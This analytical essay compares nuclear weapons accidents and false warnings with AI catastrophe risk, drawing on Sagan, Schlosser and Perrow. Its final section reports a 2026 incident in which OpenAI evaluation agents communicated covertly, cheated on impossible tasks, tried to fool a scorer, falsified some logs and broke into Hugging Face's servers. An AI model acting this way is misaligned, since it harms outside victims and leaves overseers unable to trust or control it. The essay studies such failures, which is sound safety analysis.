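# Nuclear weapons accidents and near misses as an analogy for AI catastrophe

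## What has gone wrong with nuclear weapons, and how close did it come to disaster?

Since 1945, armed forces have dropped nuclear weapons by mistake, lost them at sea, had them burn in aircraft fires and readied them in response to attacks that were not happening. No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, and no state has started a nuclear war in error. Writers on artificial intelligence use this record as an analogy in two arguments. The first concerns AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control caused by AI systems. If large and mostly careful organisations kept having accidents with their most dangerous machines, the argument goes, the same may happen with advanced AI. The second concerns whether states should put AI into nuclear command and control, which is the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders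 or withholds nuclear use.

The two main accounts are Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). Sagan, a political scientist, used the safety record of nuclear weapons to test rival theories of why organisations have accidents. Schlosser, an investigative journalist, wrote a history of American weapons accidents that follows one missile explosion in Arkansas hour by hour. He argues that the United States came closer to an accidental nuclear detonation than its government admitted, and that no system for safeguarding the weapons can work perfectly.

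The record includes both accidents to weapons and failures of warning and command. In an accident, a bomb crashes, burns or falls, and might go off where it lies. The US military calls a serious accident a broken arrow. In a failure of warning, the weapons may work as intended, but someone might use them because sensors or computers report an attack when none is under way. Such a report is called a false warning, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dealt with a famous one in 1983. Either kind of failure can produce a near miss, or close call, which is an event that caused no catastrophe but could have if one or a few further things had gone wrong. Experts mostly agree about what happened in these cases but disagree about whether it could have led to catastrophe.

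### Always and never

Commanders want a weapon that always works when they order its use and never goes off otherwise. Schlosser calls this the always/never dilemma. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), he gives the example of a bomb whose nuclear core is stored separately. The bomb cannot explode by accident, but a crew needs time to fit the core before anyone can use it.

American bombs of the early 1950s worked roughly like that. In the late 1950s, the United States introduced sealed-pit weapons, which carry the core permanently inside the explosives. These were ready to use at once, but they lacked the protection of keeping the core separate. According to documents in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a briefer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the chance of an accidental detonation "approaches zero". But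 the documents also include a February 1959 study by Sandia, the national laboratory that engineers the weapons' electrical and safety systems. Sandia concluded that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons at high readiness. It also warned that another government might mistake an accident for the start of a war.

The core of such a bomb, made of uranium or plutonium, sits inside a shell of high explosive. For a nuclear explosion, detonators around the shell must all fire within less than a microsecond of each other, so that the blast squeezes the core evenly and starts a runaway chain reaction. In a hydrogen bomb, the energy of that first explosion then ignites a second, larger stage. The detonators need a sudden pulse of high voltage from a device called the X-unit, which batteries charge only after a series of switches has closed. Weapon safety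 therefore depends mainly on keeping electricity away from the detonators.

A fire or a hard fall can set off a weapon's high explosive without electricity, so electrical safeguards are not enough. A weapon is "one-point safe" if it gives no significant nuclear yield when the explosive goes off at any single point. The American rule allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The explosion can still kill people nearby and scatter radioactive metal. Some early American designs did not meet this standard.

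Sandia began developing strong-link/weak-link devices in the late 1960s to prevent a bomb's detonators from firing electrically in an accident. The bombs that fell on North Carolina in 1961 had no such devices. A strong link is a tough switch that blocks the path to the detonators and closes only on a specific pattern of signals that stray current is very unlikely to imitate. A weak link is a part the bomb cannot fire without, and designers choose one that fails early, such as a capacitor that stops holding charge at a temperature the strong link easily survives. A burning bomb should therefore become a dud before its strong link fails.

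### Goldsboro, 1961

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber with a leaking wing went into a spin and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew members died. The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air, and carried two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each.

Sandia's engineers took the recovered bombs apart, and the National Security Archive (2022) has published fuller versions of their reports. Safing pins held each bomb's arming rods in place. The crew could pull the pins from the cockpit with a lanyard, but the twisting fuselage pulled them instead. One bomb then behaved much as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its rods slid out as it left the aircraft and triggered a pulse generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a timer. The parachute opened, and a pressure switch closed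 on the way down. The timer ran its full 42 seconds, and the high-voltage battery came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in its nose closed, which is the signal to fire. The X-unit held no charge because the arm/safe switch inside the bomb was still at "safe". A crew member turns that switch from the cockpit with a 28-volt signal.

The other bomb's parachute failed. The bomb hit a muddy field before its timer ran out, so its high-voltage battery never started. The recovery team dug out its arm/safe switch and found it pointing to "armed", but the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the contacts. Part of the bomb is still in the ground, under an easement that restricts digging.

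This accident may have come close to a four-megaton explosion. Parker Jones, a supervisor at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have moved that switch. His concern has some support, since according to an internal Sandia film transcribed in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in thirty-some other incidents. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told officials in 1963 that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented a nuclear explosion.

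Maggelet (2013), who co-wrote a documentary history of the accidents, calls the alarm "unfounded hysteria" and, on how close the bomb came to detonating, answers "Not at all." Crew members in two separate positions had to complete at least 19 checklist steps before they could arm and drop a weapon. The bomb's own batteries could not turn the arm/safe switch, and further safety switches stood between the battery and the X-unit.

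Maggelet is right that the bomb in the mud, whose switch caused alarm, could not have exploded. The case is weaker for the other bomb, because checklists do not prevent short circuits and one of the further switches, the rotary safing switch, was not an independent barrier. It drew its current through the arm/safe switch, so if the arm/safe switch had moved early enough, the rotary switch would have moved too. A few weeks later, another B-52 crashed near Yuba City, California, carrying bombs with an improved arm/safe switch. The new switch should have kept a battery from activating, but the battery activated anyway, and investigators suspected a short circuit around the switch. Stray current was therefore a real hazard in a crash, though in that case it seems to have gone no further than a low-voltage battery.

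ibiblio's *Brush with Catastrophe?* quotes the historian Chuck Hansen, who accepted both sides of the dispute. Three of the four arming steps had happened, and he knew of no accident that came closer, but he also held that the bomb could not fire unless the arming switch moved. His description seems right, but nobody has given a probability that the switch would move.

### Damascus, 1980

At about 6:30 p.m. on 18 September 1980, two airmen went down into a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, for a routine pressure check. They had left the newly mandated torque wrench in their truck and used a ratchet instead, according to Knight (2020) in *AMC Heritage*, an Air Force history column. The ratchet's eight-pound socket came off, fell about 80 feet, bounced and punctured the missile's first-stage fuel tank.

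The missile carried a nine-megaton warhead, as well as a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact. The oxidizer tank was directly above the leaking fuel tank. As the fuel tank emptied, it might no longer support the weight above it, and if the missile collapsed, the two liquids would mix and ignite. The crew had no checklist for this. Calls went out to commanders and weapons experts across the country while fuel vapour filled the silo.

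The Air Force had evacuated the crew by 9 p.m., according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, so nobody was inside to open the doors. Two airmen had to break back in with a crowbar, but they could not get through the inner blast door. Two more, David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy, got far enough to measure the vapour, and the reading was at the top of the scale. In Knight's account, they were then ordered to go back and turn on an exhaust fan, and the explosion followed shortly after; a spark from the fan is the likely cause. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas, however, both men were back on the surface awaiting instructions. The explosion, at about 3 a.m., threw the 740-ton silo door some 600 feet. Livingston died and 21 people were injured. The warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate, with no nuclear yield and no loss of radioactive material.

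Schlosser told Morley, in *Getting to Know Eric Schlosser*, that the probability of a nuclear explosion was low, but so was the probability of destroying an intercontinental missile by dropping a socket. This is a good answer to anyone confident about low probabilities, though it doesn't include an estimate. A congressional inquiry found the Titan II programme essentially reliable.

### How many accidents?

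The Pentagon lists 32 broken arrows between 1950 and 1980, and none since. Schlosser told Drollette that the number is "completely arbitrary". By Schlosser's count, 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear detonation, because the bomb was incomplete or had no core. The list also leaves out events that look much worse. In January 1961, days before the Goldsboro crash, a fighter on alert at Lakenheath in England dropped its fuel tanks on the runway as the pilot started the engines, and the fire engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosive went off. The American and British governments both denied that it had happened. In the spring of 1960, a crew unloaded an atomic bomb from a Navy aircraft with its X-unit fully charged, one step from firing.

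Schlosser also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a 225-page Defense Department document that lists about 1,000 accidents and incidents from July 1957 to March 1967. Many are trivial, as Schlosser concedes, so 1,000 is no better a count of near misses than 32. Asked for the real number, Schlosser would say only "a lot". More tellingly, Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, whom Schlosser describes as Sandia's two leading safety engineers of the Cold War, had never seen the document until Schlosser showed it to them, and had never heard of many of the incidents in it.

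There is little record of accidents in other countries. Schlosser assumes that the Soviet Union had broken arrows of its own, because he expects a state with many industrial accidents to struggle with complex weapons too. This is reasonable, but only a guess. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Eric Schlosser* (2014), he supposes that the United States has managed its weapons as well as any country, and worries about nuclear states with less technical skill. If he is right, judging the world by the American record would understate the danger.

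### The engineers and the luck

Much of *Command and Control* concerns Peurifoy, Stevens and their colleagues, who spent years pressing for safer designs. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter to the government arguing that seven air-delivered weapon systems needed to be retired or refitted. Stevens described the response as "mostly delaying actions". The engineers began carrying a display board of weapon parts ruined by fire and crushing, which infuriated some defense officials.

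After the bomber crashes of the 1960s, the last of which was at Thule in Greenland, a review set a target of at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental detonation for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. In the mid-1970s Sandia found that it could not calculate how unsafe a weapon was in some kinds of accident, so nobody could show that the arsenal met the target. Senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had occurred, more studies and gradual replacement would be enough. The Pentagon did not accept Sandia's recommendations, even in principle, until 1979. The four weapons that Sandia marked as most urgent included the B53, the bomb version of the Damascus warhead. Another weapon that worried the engineers, a short-range missile, stayed on alert bombers until Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the practice in 1990.

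No accident has set off a nuclear explosion, which Schlosser credits partly to the designers' skill and to military discipline, including that of servicemen who died trying to prevent disasters. He told Hertsgaard, in *Q&A*, that "a hell of a lot of good luck" also helped. He told Drollette that anything with a probability above zero will happen eventually. That is true over unlimited time if the yearly probability stays constant, but a one-in-a-million yearly chance adds up to only about one in ten thousand over a century, so the argument depends on the actual yearly chance. Stevens, who spent some 30 years on the problem, wrote in 2001 that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

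### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Switches inside a bomb do not protect against false warnings of an attack. American satellites and radars send data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which passes warnings to the Pentagon and to the commands that control the bombers and missiles. At about 3 a.m. on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens falsely showed hundreds of Soviet missiles on their way, and alarms sounded at several command posts (UPI, 2019).

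In the best-known version of the false alarm, which Unredacted (2012) quotes, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and reported that 2,200 missiles had been launched. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to call the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Someone had put tapes for a military exercise into the computer. The false warning certainly happened, but the aide's own notes, made public much later, cast doubt on the telephone call, and Brzezinski may have confused two separate alarms.

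On 3 June 1980 there was another false alarm, with a different cause. Screens showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents. Launch crews for Minuteman missiles apparently received warnings, and bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The changing numbers made operators suspicious, and the sensors showed no matching missiles. The cause was a faulty computer chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages over its communication lines in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip had been turning zeros into twos.

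According to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter afterwards that the automated parts of the system might mislead "from time to time", but that there was no chance of "irretrievable actions" based on ambiguous computer information. In both cases people did check, and the check worked because they had a second source of information and a few minutes to consult it. Two successes are far too little evidence for Brown's claim that there was no such chance. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes another false alarm, in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile and officers convened a conference to assess the threat.

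The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, partly blamed management. GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, found that the Air Force had tried to adapt inadequate computers for the job and had let the upgrade, which began in 1968, fall behind schedule. Four years later, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* traced the false warnings to the chip and to lax test procedures. By then, NORAD had added backup systems, but the false events had not stopped.

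## Why did the safeguards fail, and did the organisations learn?

The false warning of June 1980 came from a faulty chip combined with NORAD's own test messages, and neither would have raised an alarm alone. The American sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on combinations like this one, and Scott Sagan used the nuclear record to test it against a more optimistic theory.

### Perrow's theory and its rival

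Perrow (1984) opens *Normal Accidents* with someone trying to get to an interview. The coffee pot cracks, the car keys get locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and there is a bus strike. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, so Perrow blames the way they combine.

A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when one failure quickly causes the next, with little slack or time to step in. Perrow's argument needs both properties. Parts fail all the time in any large system, and in a complex one some failures will eventually combine in a way that nobody foresaw and that operators do not understand at first. They could work it out given enough time, but in a tightly coupled system the damage spreads before they can.

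Perrow argued that good management does not solve the problem. Complexity requires decisions by people on the spot, tight coupling requires orders from the centre, and an organisation cannot fully have both. He called the resulting failures "normal accidents" because they follow from the structure of the system, though they may be rare. He concluded that nobody should build such a system if its accidents would be terrible enough.

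High reliability theory is the view that well-designed and well-led organisations can run hazardous technologies with almost no serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed it from studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They assumed that good organisations can make up for human weakness. Sagan calls this a "much more plausible belief" than the assumption that people are perfectly rational (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the Understanding Society blog).

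They recommend four remedies. Leaders should put safety first. There should be redundancy, meaning backup parts, people or channels. A strong safety culture should let people in the field act on their own authority, as on a carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. And the organisation should learn from its errors, using simulations where real trial and error would cost too much. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reprints a table in which Sagan compared the two theories, and on these remedies they differ as follows:

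| Remedy | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put safety first | Safety becomes the organisation's main goal | Safety competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups add hidden interactions and encourage risk-taking |
| Culture and local authority | Well-trained crews handle surprises on the spot | Tight coupling needs central control, and nobody can train for the unimagined |
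| Learning from error | Experience and simulation make operations safer | Denial, poor reporting and rewritten history prevent learning |

Both theories are compatible with the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation, so Sagan looked for evidence to distinguish them. If the high reliability theorists were right, the secret record should contain few near misses and show that the military learned from them, whereas Perrow's theory predicted many near misses, some of them caused by safety devices. For *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan searched formerly classified archives, filed freedom-of-information requests and interviewed veterans. In a later chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, he calls the United States a tough test of his pessimism because it has a highly professional military under strong civilian control.

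### Two alarms in October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force spread 161 F-106 interceptors across the northern United States, according to Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021). These were single-seat fighters that could fire nuclear missiles at Soviet bombers. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other airfields in the region.

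At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the klaxon gave the signal for a Soviet attack. MeatEater's *The Bear That Almost Caused WWIII* explains that the pilots knew there would be no practice drills at this level of alert, so they thought a war had begun. They ran to their aircraft and started the engines. A commander telephoned Duluth, learned there was no attack, and got a vehicle onto the runway with its lights flashing before anyone took off.

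In *Did a Minnesota Bear Almost Cause World War III?*, Beach Combing (2014) doubts the usual story that the intruder was a bear, because that explanation came out only years later and the intruder may have been a serviceman returning late. More importantly, Beach Combing points out that the planes were interceptors meant to shoot down aircraft over North America, not bombers setting off for Moscow, as popular versions have it. The worst plausible outcome was a nuclear missile fired at an airliner, or at one of the many American bombers in the air that week. Sagan himself told Racket that there were "many steps to all-out nuclear war". Volk Field was therefore a near miss for a nuclear explosion over the United States, but much further from causing a nuclear war.

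Three days later, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* gives the predicted impact time as 9:02 a.m. An operator had loaded a test tape simulating a Cuban attack, and a satellite had appeared on the instruments at the same time. Officers mistook the simulation for a real attack. According to Sagan, they discovered the mistake only when the expected explosion did not come.

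Both incidents involved small faults that combined in ways nobody had planned for, as Perrow would expect. The recovery at Volk Field fits high reliability theory better, because someone on the spot had doubts and the authority to act on them. The military's response to Moorestown is harder to defend. Sagan reports that it left the relevant procedures unchanged, and 17 years later another test tape caused the false warning of 1979. By then the warning system had improved, and officers could check the alarm against other sensors within minutes, but the military still had not reliably kept simulated attacks out of live computers.

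### The bomber over Thule

Thule, in Greenland, had one of the large radars that the United States built to detect Soviet missiles. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, worried that if the radar link went dead, the cause could be either a broken connection or a Soviet warhead. NORAD therefore placed "bomb alarms" at the base, sensors that would report a nuclear explosion by radio. Strategic Air Command wanted more certainty and a source of warning under its own control, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base, whose crew could see whether an attack had happened.

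These bombers belonged to the airborne alert force and carried hydrogen bombs. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or at the command's headquarters imagined that one might crash near the base and cause a nuclear explosion. If the explosion were close enough, it would have knocked out the radar and triggered the bomb alarms, and the bomber's crew would not have answered the radio, so all the checks would have pointed to a Soviet attack.

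In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule. There was no nuclear explosion, but the crash contaminated the area with plutonium, and the United States ended airborne alert the next day, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. Nobody knows how likely a nuclear yield was, or whether a president would have launched on such evidence. But the design was flawed however likely these outcomes were, because a precaution against ambiguous warnings could itself have produced a convincing false one.

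Backup checks add much less protection when a single event can make them all wrong, which engineers call a common-mode error. If three independent checks each wrongly confirm one false alarm in a hundred, all three will be wrong together for one false alarm in a million. But if one false alarm in ten thousand comes from an event that makes all three wrong at once, the combined error rate rises to about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher. A fourth check exposed to the same event would hardly help.

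*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan's paper on guards at nuclear plants, gives two reasons besides common-mode error to distrust backups. One is social shirking, where people take less care because they expect someone else to check. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Sagan writes in *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book for The American Scholar, that everyone assumed someone else had looked at the missiles. The bomber sat on runways for more than 24 hours without the usual armed guards, and in an emergency its pilots would not have known that they had nuclear weapons aboard.

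The other reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 partly because its joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. The cold threatened both seals, and both failed.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system as it gained more guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that such arguments prove only that planners must think carefully about how many guards to have. Extra guards may still bring a large benefit. Bunn is right, and notes that Sagan agrees. Backup sources of information exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they did not share the fault that produced the warnings.

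### Blame and secrecy

Perrow's theory mainly concerns the structure of systems, and Sagan adds politics to it. Some leaders in a large organisation care most about safety, while others care most about output, their unit's budget or their own promotion. These competing interests help to explain why organisations build risky systems. They also explain some of the backups, since an organisation needs to be seen to act after an accident, and a new backup can bring a unit more money and independence. Borrie writes that the Air Force kept its ageing liquid-fuelled Titan missiles in service longer than was safe because they were useful bargaining chips in arms talks with the Soviet Union.

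Conflicting interests also distort what an organisation knows about itself. Senior officers have a reason to blame the operator: it clears them, and firing someone is usually cheaper than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they avoid reporting incidents when they can. Strong discipline and loyalty, which high reliability theorists recommend, can make the problem worse if they lead people to protect the organisation's reputation and ignore outsiders.

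In the worst example in *More Will Be Worse*, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles at the height of the 1962 crisis so that they could launch them without anyone else's authority. This seriously breached the safety rules, and when investigators came after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities. After the Damascus explosion of 1980, the Air Force said that nobody had ordered David Livingston, the airman who died, to turn on the fan. Jeff Kennedy, who was with Livingston, strongly disputed this.

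Sagan concludes that the military learned little. During a brief nuclear alert in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, commanders repeated many of the dangerous practices of the Cuban missile crisis. Even after an armed B-52 crashed near Thule in 1968, Strategic Air Command planned to fly armed B-52s over the base in future crises.

His own evidence also shows, however, that the organisations did learn. In The American Scholar he credits Damascus and other accidents with prompting the move to solid missile fuel, less sensitive explosives and better safety devices inside the warheads. Civilians cancelled airborne alert after a series of bomber crashes. Much of the pressure for these changes came from civilian officials and Sandia's engineers, who were outside the commands that operated the weapons. Concealing an incident such as the one at Malmstrom prevented outsiders from applying that pressure.

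### Does the clean record count against Perrow?

An obvious objection to Sagan is that no weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, which is what high reliability theory would predict. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute. It doesn't include an expected accident rate, so a believer can respond to any number of safe years by saying that the accident has not happened yet, and can count every near miss as support.

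Sagan concedes part of this. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety*, reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the commands did better than anyone should reasonably have expected and that the problems did not come from incompetence. But he puts the burden of proof on the optimists, who should not, as Borrie quotes him, "simply refer back to a perfect safety record that never really existed". His research also partly answers the charge that Perrow's theory cannot be tested. Evidence that organisations promptly reported their near misses and reformed after them would have counted against the theory, and Sagan mostly found the opposite. This is good evidence that the organisations learned poorly, though it does little to show how likely a catastrophe was.

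Others find the near misses less alarming. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Tertrais argues that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful, so luck is the wrong explanation. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* also credits individual judgement, but adds that people often exercised it by disobeying protocol, and concludes that the world has been lucky. The two accounts differ over whether the organisations deserve the credit. They do if an officer made a check that the rules required, but not if safety depended on having someone on duty who would break the rules.

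### Criticism of both theories

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes a similar distinction between reliability and safety. Reliable operators follow their instructions, so an operator who prevents an accident by ignoring them is unreliable but safe. Reliable equipment can also be unsafe. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as designed. Its legs sent a spurious signal as they unfolded, and the software interpreted this as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

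Some critics mainly object that high reliability theorists studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart. Researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when safety was the main goal and crews could delay or divert a landing. A sailor could also abort a landing but not order one. These cases don't show that an organisation can safely run a tightly coupled system with conflicting goals, such as missiles on alert.

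They also think that Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy. Designers can instead remove the hazard, use safer materials or loosen the coupling, and these measures often make a system simpler. The nuclear record supports this view. Solid fuel removed the danger that destroyed the Damascus silo, and a weak link disables a burning bomb without anyone acting. Sagan similarly wants nuclear states to keep small arsenals, with weapon components stored apart from the missiles and aircraft and with civilians in control of the warheads. Such an arsenal would be slower to use, however, and the military has often refused to accept the delay.

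The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks both camps look too late in a system's life. His *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that many military accidents go back to decisions that contractors and procurement officials made years before anyone used the software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, they fix the requirements first and ask operators for their views near the end, when changes are expensive.

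Ding's strongest example is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. RCA did not include one, so the crew had to work this out during combat by comparing altitude readings. The Navy's 153-page investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

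In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot air defence batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents that killed three airmen. Training exercises had already shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe. An accident caused by a known fault that nobody repaired is not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, and better training can do little to prevent it. Ding's cases are all American, none involves nuclear weapons, and he grants that several causes overlap in each. But his account also fits the government auditors' criticism of how the Air Force equipped NORAD.

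### Has the risk of a false warning fallen?

In *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, Wildeford (2022) counts ten incidents that had some real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange, and none since 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a research rocket for a missile. Detection technology has improved, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from over 63,000 to under 14,000. Wildeford puts the chance of another incident between 2022 and 2032 at about 28%, and the chance that any one incident escalates at about 5%. Multiplying the two gives 1.4%, which he reports as roughly 2%.

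The 5% comes from a formula and does not depend on how close each incident came to a nuclear exchange. Wildeford starts from a guess of about one in 11 and lowers it to one in 21 after ten incidents without an exchange. Nuño Sempere, commenting on the post, objects that people can only make this calculation in a world that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. But Sempere also thinks the starting guess is too high, and a lower one would reduce the estimate.

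Another commenter doubts that warning systems have become safer overall. The sensors are better, but they now feed into larger networks with more places for a fault to start, which is Perrow's argument. China's move towards launching on warning, before enemy missiles land, would also mean that a third major power could act on a false alarm.

Secrecy is a more basic difficulty. Six of Wildeford's ten incidents are mainly American, and none comes from China, France, Israel, India, North Korea, Pakistan or Britain. Some of these states have probably had close calls. American documents generally stay classified for 25 years, and Sagan thought the cases he found were "just the tip of the iceberg". Some incidents become public quickly, as the Russian one did. But in 2022 most American records from after 1997 would still have been classified, so researchers could have found few incidents from those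 years even if there had been many.

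## What can the nuclear record show about the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Even if researchers knew of every nuclear incident since 1945, they could infer little about the size of the risk from the absence of a catastrophe. The same is true of AI, which has a much shorter record.

### What a clean record rules out

The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. If the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, p, and each year is independent, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − p)^77, which drops below 5% once p is above about 3.8%. At 95% confidence, the record rules out a constant risk above about 3.8% a year, but nothing lower. A risk of 1% a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century, but would still leave a 46% chance of going 77 years without one. Ruling out a 1% risk with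 the same confidence would take about 300 years without a nuclear war.

Widely used AI chatbots have existed for only four years. By the same calculation, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a constant annual risk above about 53%.

Surviving many near misses is not very informative either. If ten near misses each had a 10% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 95% confidence, surviving ten near misses rules out only an average chance of disaster above about 26% per near miss.

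None of this shows that the risk was high. A yearly risk of one in a million would also produce a clean record, so anyone who thinks the danger was serious needs other evidence, such as the state of the switches in the Goldsboro bombs.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant and that events are independent. Nuclear war was surely more likely in October 1962 than in most months, so 3.8% is at best a limit on the average. Both assumptions fail badly for AI. The chatbots of 2022 answered questions, while the models of 2026 work for long periods as agents, pursuing tasks on their own with software tools. Four years without a catastrophe, mostly with weaker systems, are poor evidence about the stronger ones. Failures are not independent either, because companies run thousands of copies of one model and all the copies share its flaws.

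### Are AI systems complex and tightly coupled?

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) drew on Sagan and Schlosser to make an early argument that AI is prone to Perrow's normal accidents. Machine-learning systems are opaque even to the people who run them, and many act too fast for an operator to step in. Automatic safeguards add parts that can themselves fail unnoticed, and competition pushes developers to release systems early. Maas allowed for exceptions. A court that uses software to advise on sentences acts slowly enough for someone to catch an error, and in fields such as healthcare everyone involved wants the system to be safe. In a 2019 article on arms control, Maas extended the argument to military AI but conceded that military AI differs from nuclear weapons in key ways.

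This was mostly a forecast in 2018, but an incident in July 2026 provides a test. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into software, with some safeguards off so that it could see their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers.

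Several small faults combined to produce the attack. Some of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them soon worked out how to get the right answers by cheating, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without trying to fool it.

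In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew other agents in. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Perrow's theory predicts this kind of confluence, and each element would probably have done little harm alone.

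The evidence for tight coupling is weaker, because OpenAI's staff had weeks to act, even though hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of the first successful break-in. A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using a shared internal service to pass messages, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down, fixed the weakness they had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to communicate.

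OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only after a further alert on 19 July.

Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, attributes the incident to basic engineering lapses. Nobody was properly monitoring the network traffic, and agents could tamper with the record of their own actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the records it examined, all apparently small trials, although OpenAI maintains that no attempt it saw changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Haldar's explanation fits the timeline better than Perrow's. Complexity explains why the agents' behaviour was a surprise in May or June, but by 7 July OpenAI had received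 two warnings. The fact that OpenAI continued after them looks more like the failures to learn that Sagan found in the military. Those failures are easier to correct than a system that moves too fast for anyone to stop.

### Was the attack a near miss?

The break-in was itself an accident, and it had a victim. Whether it was also a near miss for an AI catastrophe depends on how much more would have had to go wrong to cause one. At Goldsboro, the failure of one switch would arguably have been enough for a nuclear bomb to detonate.

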